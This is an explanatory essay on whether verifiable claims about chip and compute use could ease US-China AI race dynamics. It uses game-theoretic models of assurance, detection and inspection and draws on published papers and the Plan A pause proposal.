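# Whether verifiable claims about compute use could ease AI race dynamics

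## Compute, verifiable claims and the logic of a race

An AI race is a competition in which companies or governments hurry to build more capable AI systems than their rivals. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that leaders in the United States and China have indicated that they see their countries in such a race. Both governments have also acknowledged that the technology could be dangerous. Some researchers have proposed slowing the race by giving each side the means to check how much computing power the other is using, and for what. A side that could see its rival holding back would have less reason to rush. Whether this would work depends a great deal on why the rivals are racing.

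### Why rivals build what they fear

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition can lead companies to cut safety testing. Customers, courts and regulators normally give a firm reasons to make its products safe. But testing takes time, which puts a firm at a disadvantage when the first to finish a new kind of system collects the largest reward. If one firm cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish further back, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. Once all of them have cut, they are in roughly the same relative positions as before, but their products are riskier. This is a "race to the bottom" on safety. Drug companies also gain from being early, and Askell and colleagues think they mostly avoid this outcome because regulation, liability and market pressure keep safety above a certain floor.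 They also concede that their analysis depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, which AI may not offer.

Governments have no regulator above them to set minimum standards. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe the usual objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost everything. Critics argue that two states might both be better off if both stopped, but that each does better for itself by continuing. US Vice President JD Vance gave a version of this argument when an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

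*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a numerical example of how a government could fear a technology and still build it. Suppose US officials think there is a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in a loss of control that threatens human survival. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and they consider that outcome equally bad because it ends in either the same loss of control or Chinese military dominance. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and abstaining carries a 20% risk, so they build, even though the example includes no reward for winning. The 20% is a belief about a rival, so good evidence that lowered it below 10% would give them reason to stop.

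### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to write this down. Take two sides, A and B, each of which either restrains itself or races. Four letters stand for what one side gets:

- C, if both sides restrain
- T, if it races while the other restrains
- R, if both race
- S, if it restrains while the other races

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

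Table 1. Prisoner's dilemma (C = 10, T = 12, R = 1, S = 0)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | C, C: 10, 10 | S, T: 0, 12 |
| A races | T, S: 12, 0 | R, R: 1, 1 (equilibrium) |

If B restrains, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 1 each, even though each would get 10 if both restrained.

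In an assurance game, C is above T and R is above S. Other names for it are trust dilemma and stag hunt.

Table 2. Assurance game (C = 10, T = 2, R = 1, S = 0)

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | C, C: 10, 10 (equilibrium) | S, T: 0, 2 |
| A races | T, S: 2, 0 | R, R: 1, 1 (equilibrium) |

If B restrains, A now gets 10 by restraining and only 2 by racing, so it restrains. If B races, A still prefers 1 to 0 and races as well. Each side wants to do whatever the other does, which gives two equilibria: both restrain, or both race. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a side that expects the other to race will race too. (The numbers are Katzke and Futerman's. Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that restrains and the 0 to the side that races, which contradicts their own description of the game, so Table 2 follows the description.)

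The two tables differ only in T, the value of racing while the other side holds back. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about the size of T. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the pessimistic case, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. However, the formula has no term for catastrophe, so racing is almost certain to look like the better choice.

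Katzke and Futerman argue that T is low. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, and losing control of such a system would threaten the country that built it. Winning alone is then worth much less than it first appears. Katzke and Futerman assume without argument that governments are rational and well informed about all this.

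Roussel and colleagues argue that the game states face depends on how bad a government thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with the prize for winning. They use "Preemption" for the conditions under which a race is the only stable outcome, a category somewhat wider than the prisoner's dilemma. Under "Trust", both states prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, and the distinction matters for policy because such a game is easier to fix. Askell and colleagues, who list trust among five factors that favor cooperation, point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

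### Compute and claims about it

Compute is the processing that trains or runs an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The word can also mean the chips that do the processing, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes the data centers and electricity too. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both use the same chips, so a rival who knows how many chips a company has can work out how much training the company could do, but not how much it did.

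A verifiable claim, in the sense that matters for a race, is a statement about one's own conduct that a distrustful outsider can check against evidence. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Three examples will come up repeatedly:

- No training run above a stated size took place.
- These chips did only inference.
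- This is the full list of our large clusters.

A cluster is a large group of connected chips that can work on one job. The "stated size" in the training-run claim is a compute threshold above which an agreement requires a developer to declare a run, submit it to monitoring, or not carry it out. The claims also depend on one another. Finding no oversized run on any declared cluster would prove little if the prover had left another cluster off the list.

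Gan describes a recent plan by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and then pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute and trains models only in audited clusters, while inspectors count chips and audit data centers.

### The 2020 report

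The idea of building AI policy around verifiable claims owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, and its authors came from 30 institutions, including OpenAI and the University of Cambridge. They included all three people who wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation.

The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* starts from the large number of ethics principles that AI companies had published by then. These principles are not binding, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows them. The report draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that support safety, rather than the company's publicity. It argues that AI developers need something similar, and it defines verifiable claims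 as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, because a good check makes a claim more or less likely but usually leaves some doubt.

Most of the report deals with safety, security, fairness and privacy, often with users and regulators in mind, but it also addresses rivalry between developers. Its methods were meant to help answer, among other questions, whether a developer could verify that its competitors were following best practices rather than cutting corners. The report also warns that a lack of verifiable claims could foster or worsen a race to the bottom, in both commercial and military settings.

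In one of their report's ten recommendations, Brundage and colleagues asked one or more AI labs to estimate the compute behind a single project in great detail, and then to report on whether others could adopt the same methods. Developers had no standard way to count compute. A project may run on several kinds of chip, or build on a model that someone else has trained. It may also mix 8-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which place different demands on the hardware even though each step counts as one operation. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for similar work.

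Better counting would also help an auditor find what a developer had left out. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second can do at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If the developer accounts for only half of that, the auditor can ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. They might have been idle, or the developer might have used them for an undeclared training run. Brundage and colleagues mention that an auditor could notice more available compute than the audited project reportedly used. They proposed only a pilot by willing labs, though, not mandatory comprehensive reporting, and they described compute accounting as insufficient on its own.

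An appendix to the report covers arms control. No outside authority can force a state to keep an arms agreement, so states mostly deter cheating by threatening to respond in kind. A state that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the rival is cheating and start cheating itself. According to the appendix, agreements are more likely to succeed when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, when states can check compliance, and when few states have to take part. The appendix describes a broad ban on military AI as unlikely to succeed and focuses mostly on lethal autonomous weapons. Its short passage on hardware anticipates much of the later work on compute.

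### Why compute

Brundage and colleagues called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, and it is made from physical materials, which inspectors can count and track. By contrast, anyone who has data, code or trained models can copy them at almost no cost. Brundage and colleagues described these remarks as exploratory and expected major practical difficulties.

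Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse compare compute to the uranium that nuclear inspectors monitor. Compute is traceable and quantifiable, and a few companies control its production. Katzke and Futerman add that other states could easily observe the construction of the massive data centers that a superintelligence project would need, without inspectors entering them. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites or get the same result from much less compute.

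Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledge an important gap in the comparison with uranium. Uranium enriched for weapons differs physically from reactor fuel, but a chip used for a month of prohibited training looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, because computations leave no physical trace. Claims about how many chips exist are therefore easier to check than claims about how they were used, and engineers have proposed various methods for checking their use.

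Compute is also only a proxy for what rivals really worry about, the capabilities of the other side's AI. Brundage and colleagues noted that experts disagreed about how much progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Claims about compute are narrow, and Brundage and colleagues also observed that narrow claims are easier to verify but tend to matter less to society than broad ones, such as the claim that a system is safe.

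### The argument and the doubt

The case for checking compute as a way to ease a race runs roughly as follows:

1. Each side fears the technology enough to prefer that both restrain rather than that both race (C is above R).
2. Neither side can tell whether the other is restraining, and each fears being the only one that does (S is the worst outcome).
3. Building the most capable AI takes a great deal of compute, which is physical and hard to hide.
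4. Each side can therefore make claims about its compute that the other can check.
5. If one side starts to race, the other will find out and start racing too, so the first gains little from its head start (T falls below C).
6. The rivals are then in an assurance game, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and the checks give each side enough confidence to choose it.

People who think the rivals are already in an assurance game can skip step 5, because in their view T is low and the rivals lack only confidence in each other. Katzke and Futerman hold this view. For anyone who believes Table 1 describes the situation, the argument depends mostly on step 5.

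Verification may merely document what the rivals already want to do. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that verification "doesn't change the payoffs of the game", and they consider political will a greater barrier than technology. They cite Allan Krass, who wrote in 1985 that nuclear verification could at most help governments that already recognize the danger of an arms race and have the will to act on it. In Table 1, even if A is certain that B is restraining, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by restraining, so it still races. The prospect of a response from B might stop A, but B has to be able and willing to respond in time, and an inspection can only show B when to do so.

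Brundage and colleagues also worried that people might not check claims even when they could, and that those harmed by a claim found to be false might lack the power to do anything about it. They concluded that regulation would be necessary alongside their proposals.

The doubt also affects how to read the historical evidence, because governments that agree to inspections may be the ones that had already decided to hold back. Inspections and restraint would then tend to appear together even if the inspections had caused none of the restraint.

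## Models in which trust in a rival's restraint is enough

Simple algebra shows how confident a side in an assurance game must be that its rival will hold back before it is better off holding back too, and when no amount of confidence would be enough.

### How confident a side has to be

Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will restrain itself. If A restrains, it can expect pC + (1 − p)S. If A races, it can expect pT + (1 − p)R. Restraint is better when

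pC + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)R

which rearranges to

p(C − T) > (1 − p)(R − S)

The left side is what A gains by restraining if B also restrains, multiplied by the chance that B does. The right side is what A loses by restraining if B races, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, p*:

p* = (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]

A does better to restrain when it thinks the probability that B will restrain is above p*. With the payoffs in Table 2 (C = 10, T = 2, R = 1, S = 0), p* is 1 / (8 + 1), or 1/9, so A does better to restrain even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that B will. If T rises to 8, so that racing against a restrained rival is nearly as good as mutual restraint, p* rises to 1 / (2 + 1), or 1/3.

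The formula applies only when C is greater than T. In the prisoner's dilemma of Table 1, T is 12, so A expects 10p from restraint and 12p + (1 − p), or 11p + 1, from racing. Racing is better by p + 1 for every p, so even proof that B is holding back would not make restraint the better choice. This advantage grows from 1 to 2 as A becomes more certain of B's restraint.

### Five things that could change the choice

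Askell and colleagues use the same inequality, with different letters, for two AI companies that are each deciding whether to keep their investment in safety at an acceptable level. Each of their five factors that favor cooperation corresponds to one quantity in the inequality. The last column of Table 3 shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time by half a point, starting from the game with T = 8, where p* is 33%.

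Table 3. The five factors and the break-even probability

| Factor | Meaning | Change | New p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | More confidence that the other side will cooperate | p rises | 33% (no change) |
| Shared Upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | C rises | 29% |
| Low Exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | S rises | 20% |
| Low Advantage | Exploiting the other's cooperation gains less | T falls | 29% |
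| Shared Downside | Mutual defection is worse | R falls | 20% |

(A footnote in the paper has cooperation becoming more attractive as T rises and S falls. It appears to swap the two, since it contradicts both the main text and the inequality.)

Suppose B truthfully reports that it is complying with an agreement, and A can check the report. Taken alone, the report affects only High Trust. It raises A's p, but it does not make mutual restraint more valuable, protect A if B later changes course, or reduce what A could gain by racing ahead.

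A fine, by contrast, changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues note that regulators can raise the cost of neglecting safety, which affects both Low Advantage and Shared Downside. A fine of 3 on any side that races would lower T in Table 1 from 12 to 9 and R from 1 to −2. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The regulator would need some way of knowing who had raced, so verification could still matter a great deal.

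Askell and colleagues think that trust and incentives reinforce each other. If B sees that A trusts it more, B has reason to expect A to cooperate, and B's own trust should rise. Distrust can spread in the same way. One good report could therefore have a larger effect than the first change in A's estimate suggests. But this cycle requires a game in which confidence leads to restraint. If both sides know that the payoffs are those of Table 1, A's growing trust in B gives B no reason to expect restraint from A.

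### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman try to show that a race to superintelligence does not fit Table 1. They start from two premises that they attribute to people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both premises should expect a race to go badly, even for the winner.

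One danger is war. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to arrive as a sudden jump in military power and undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed rival who saw this coming would have reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a conventional strike that it hoped to keep limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

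- China does not realize how important superintelligence is. But then the United States has no Chinese project to race against.
- China does not know how close the American project is to success. This is unlikely, since the project would be enormous.
- China expects to win the race itself. But then the race is so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

Spying is a further problem because the United States loses its lead if China can steal American research, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

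Another danger is losing control of a system that could defeat every army. The sudden jump that would make the advantage decisive would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign rivals, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

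All three dangers apply to a country that races while its rival holds back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think T is below C. They also think a country would still rather race than be the only one to stop. Together these two preferences make an assurance game, or trust dilemma.

The argument about war is probably the weakest of the three. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing because of the risks of defeat, war and loss of control, but they give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis,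 and they think a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table has its 2 and 0 swapped. As printed, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither side would need assurance about the other. The mistake does not affect the rest of their argument.

### Could imperfect verification be enough?

Katzke and Futerman contrast verification with a commitment device, which changes a player's payoffs so that cooperating is its best choice even if the other player defects. A public promise is a weak example, because a player that breaks it loses some credibility. They doubt that any realistic promise between states could outweigh a threat to survival. They argue that verification leaves the payoffs unchanged, because each side would still race if it saw the other racing.

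However, they also say that neither side has reason to defect because the other would see it and defect too. This describes deterrence rather than a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, A prefers to restrain alongside B even if nobody would ever notice A racing. If A holds back because B would see and respond, A is restrained by the effect of detection on what it can expect from racing.

They also argue that verification could be far from perfect, because the critical probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and they think the dangers of a race make this gap very wide. In the letters used here, the gap is C − R, but p* depends on C − T and R − S. In Table 2 the gap is 9 and p* is 1/9. If T rises from 2 to 9.9, the gap is still 9, but p* becomes 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 91%. The gap can even widen while p* rises. With C = 20, T = 19, R = 1 and S = 0, the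 gap is 19 and p* is 1/2.

A worse catastrophe does not necessarily help either. Suppose a new danger takes 5 points from a country whenever its rival races. R and S both fall by 5, the gap widens from 9 to 14, and p* stays at 1/9. A danger that also hits a country racing alone would lower p*, because it would lower T. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are mostly of this kind. So their conclusion may well be right if their premises are, but because winning alone is worth little, not because a mutual race is so bad.

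For example, suppose A begins with only 20% confidence that B is restraining itself. Inspectors never accuse an innocent country, and they detect a violation 60% of the time. In 100 such cases, B is restraining itself in 20, and the inspectors report nothing wrong in any of them. B is racing in the other 80, and the inspectors miss it in 32. A clean report therefore raises A's confidence to 20 out of 52, or 38%.

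- If T is 2, A needs only 11% confidence and would have restrained without any inspection.
- If T is 8, A needs 33%, so these rather poor inspections are enough.
- If T is 9.9, A needs 91%, and the inspectors would have to catch 97.5% of violations.
- If T is 12, perfect inspections would not be enough.

Katzke and Futerman add that verification might play only a small part, because two rational governments would understand that neither had reason to defect. But rational governments could still reach either of the two equilibria. Katzke and Futerman also make a more modest and more plausible suggestion, that inspections could establish some initial trust, which would then grow as both sides kept the agreement. They expect governments to tolerate some leakage of secrets for such a valuable agreement, though Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because governments fear such leaks.

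### What the two camps believe

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* reaches the opposite conclusion about the game by valuing relative capability. Suppose fast development gives a country a capability of 3 and careful development gives it 1, and suppose its security is its own capability minus twice its rival's. The payoffs are then:

- C = 1 − 2 = −1
- T = 3 − 2 = 1
- R = 3 − 6 = −3
- S = 1 − 6 = −5

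This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 2 points more than restraint whatever the rival does, because a country's choice affects only its own capability. The result depends on the multiple of the rival's capability that the security formula subtracts. If the multiple were one half, both sides would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and neither would want an agreement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* requires only that the multiple be above zero, but with the security formula alone, it must be above 1 to produce a prisoner's dilemma.

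The paper leaves catastrophe out of the formula on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a prospective one. If a race by either country instead brings an expected loss of K to both, T, R and S each fall by K and C stays at −1. When K is above 2, T is below C and the countries are in an assurance game. With K = 3, p* is 2/3, and with K = 10 it is 1/5. A government can therefore care about relative power exactly as much as the paper assumes and still prefer mutual restraint, as long as it expects a large enough loss from catastrophe.

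A post on the online forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, splits this loss into its probability and its size. In the post's model, the winner's AI either works as intended or causes a catastrophe for everyone. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint if the probability of catastrophe is above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the catastrophic loss. Above this threshold, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. The threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is 9 times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W. The value of losing to the rival does not appear in this calculation, so the author concludes that fear of losing can never turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

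That is correct, but fear of losing still affects how much assurance a country needs. With W = 1, D = 9 and the value of losing at −1, p* is about 90% when the chance of catastrophe is 11%, just past the switch, and 44% when the chance is 20%. But if a government thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as the catastrophe, the 20% case requires 80% confidence, so an agreement that is possible in theory can still demand very good verification.

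One reader of the post also questioned how much winning is worth. The reader argued that a leader might hope to use superintelligence to escape aging and death, which would make winning worth far more to that leader than to the country.

Roussel and colleagues put both kinds of belief into one model. A state that pauses in their model can still build superintelligence later, with maximum safety, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They chose 15% after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, and they measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues then give these ranges:

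- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

The middle range requires trust, which verification can build. In the highest range, neither state needs that trust. If losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning, rather than nothing, the boundaries between the ranges fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

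In the model, a state that is ahead may also pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees its only chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The state behind would race even if the leader proved that it had stopped, so the proof would not make the leader safer.

Two publications from RAND, an American research organization, have broadly similar findings. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and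 misalignment, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether winning alone would be dangerous for the winner and whether governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman think both are true. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats a lead as security and assumes that governments give little weight to a catastrophe that has not happened yet. There is some evidence about what people believe, though no experiment can settle what superintelligence would do. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues expect complacency to make governments underestimate the danger of losing control. If they are right, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* may describe how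 governments currently see the race better than Katzke and Futerman do, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the danger.

Each government also has to judge what the other believes. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and risks. They conclude that incentives will favor acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the risks and knows that the other does too. Checks on compute can provide only part of that knowledge. They can show one government that its rival has stopped large training runs, but the rival may have stopped because it fears the technology or because it is short of chips. Only in the first case would the rival have reason to keep holding back once it had enough chips to race.

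## Models in which detection and response deter a secret advance

Even in the prisoner's dilemma of Table 1, checking can deter A from racing in secret if B would find out and respond by racing too.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose A races in secret while B restrains itself. Let q be the probability that B finds out and responds in time. If B does, both sides are racing and A gets R. If B does not, A has achieved a breakout, meaning a secret advance that the rival fails to answer in time, and gets T. A therefore does at least as well by restraining when

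C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T

Solving for q gives the least detection probability that deters A, q*:

q* = (T − C) / (T − R)

The numerator is what A gains from a successful breakout compared with mutual restraint, and the denominator is what A loses if B catches it. With the payoffs in Table 1 (C = 10, T = 12, R = 1, S = 0), q* is 2/11, or about 18%, so A would still do better to restrain even if B missed four out of five secret races.

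Deterrence depends as much on B's response as on detection. If B detected the race and did nothing, A would still get 12. If B responded so late that A kept part of its lead and got 5 instead of 1, q* would rise to 2/7, or 29%. If A still got 10 or more, detection would not deter it.

Detection also protects a side that restrains while its rival cheats, because that side now has some chance of getting R instead of S. Table 4 shows how the game changes if each side has the same chance of catching the other. The last column gives p*, the confidence a side needs in its rival's restraint.

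Table 4. The game of Table 1 with detection and response

| Chance of timely detection (q) | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | No confidence is enough |
| 2/11 (18%) | 10 | 0.18 | 100% |
| 25% | 9.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.25% |

When q is above 2/11, racing alone is worth less than the 10 that each side gets from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. As Katzke and Futerman point out, verification does not change the value of each outcome, but it makes a side that cheats less likely to get the outcome it wants. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because restraining alone is worth less than the 1 that each side gets from a mutual race.

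Their claim that a wide gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing makes verification easier also fits this game better than the trust dilemma. T − R is the sum of T − C and C − R, so widening the gap, C − R, lowers q*. If R fell from 1 to −8 in Table 1, q* would fall from 18% to 10%. But B would then lose 8 points by answering A's race, so A might not believe that B would do it.

Game theorists study related problems as inspection games. An inspector pays for each inspection, and the inspected party gains from any violation the inspector misses. If inspections always expose a violation in time, then with the numbers in Table 1, cheating brings no expected gain once the chance of an inspection reaches 2/11. But an inspector who expects no cheating has a reason to save money by inspecting less, which makes cheating worthwhile again. In equilibrium the inspector therefore checks at random,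 and the other party sometimes cheats. The inspector can do better by publicly committing to a rate slightly above 2/11. Gan cites Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified* (1996) for models of guaranteed detection, timely inspection and deterrence, and applies the same ideas to a pause in AI development.

### Plan A

Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, prompted this work. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

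Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives a summary of how the agreement would work. (He wrote a small part of the plan.) The agreement has to be worth having even if each government expects the other to cheat as much as it can. It has three main steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, and inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a licensed customer.
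2. They establish where all existing chips are, using sales records to trace most of those outside large data centers.
3. They move the chips to secure data centers that both sides can audit.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The countries would then let companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on making more advanced AI safe.

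### The payoffs and the threat to restart

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that have agreed to pause their research on more capable AI. Each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, which the two would split equally in a race or under an agreement. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. For example, mutual restraint gives each country a 90% chance of keeping survival and half of the control, less the cost of pausing:

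C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

The same method gives T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race.

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of 1 and 4, and the results depend heavily on them. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, C and T would both be 1.6, and a secret advance would bring no gain. If it were worth 8, q* would be 50%, compared with 32% in his example.

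For detection to deter a secret advance, the country that discovers it must also prefer restarting its own program to waiting. In the example, it gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. Restarting wins back half of the strategic control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. But it also adds 0.6 in development costs, and the extra risk lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2. The threat to restart is therefore credible, though not by a wide margin.

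### The price of monitoring

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance and then choose, without seeing each other's choice, whether to comply or advance in secret. Findings of a secret advance arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. If the rival has w months in which to respond, the probability that at least one finding arrives in time is

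q = 1 − e^(−mw)

The response window w is the time a country has to detect and answer a secret advance before it becomes decisive. Under Gan's payoffs, the probability of detection within this window needed to deter a secret advance is q* = (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. With a 12-month window, monitoring reaches this probability at a rate of 0.032 findings per month, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to uncover a secret program.

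A country that cheats has a 68% chance of escaping detection and getting a payoff of 3.2, and a 32% chance of being caught and getting 1.0, for an average of about 2.5. Complying guarantees 2.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. Slightly better monitoring would make cheating worse than complying.

However, a country might still cheat if its leaders valued control more than the model assumes, underestimated the inspectors or liked taking risks, and it would then succeed 68% of the time. A government might therefore reasonably want much better protection than deterrence requires. Reducing a breakout's chance of success to 10%, for example, would take about 0.19 findings per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

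The two countries would not accept that much monitoring. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Even at this limit, about half of breakouts would succeed in a 12-month window. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each side's payoff by no more than that side gains from cooperating.

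The cost of 27 is also a chosen number, and it covers resources but not the secrets that foreign inspectors might learn. Gan also assumes that findings are always true. If false alarms started a race 20% of the time when both countries were complying, cooperation would be worth 2.2 instead of 2.5, and deterrence would require a detection probability of about 45%.

### Why the response window shrinks

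The follower in the example starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn as the follower gets closer. Catching up therefore takes 12 months instead of six. (The six and 12 months come from judgments in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, not from measurements.)

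During a pause that both sides respect, neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both continue to install chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that began to cheat after a year of the pause would have twice the research capacity it had at the start, so it would catch up sooner. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, even though its visible lead had not changed.

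Table 5. The response window during the pause

| Month of the pause | Months to answer an advance by the follower | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so cooperation is still better than racing at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

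A fixed deadline for detection would fail for the same reason. Suppose negotiators required inspectors to find any secret program within a year, which suits the 12-month window at the start. If the follower cheated at month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, the inspectors would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader. The deadline would have to get shorter as the pause went on.

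### What moves the date

Table 6. Last month in which an agreement is supportable

| Case | Month |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower is six months behind but has the leader's compute | Never |
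| Equal countries, where a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest benefit in the table. At half the cost, the agreement lasts for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8 of the proposed 36-month pause. After that, too little of the pause remains for a secret program to catch up. At double the cost, the countries would need a 13.8-month window, which they do not have even at the start.

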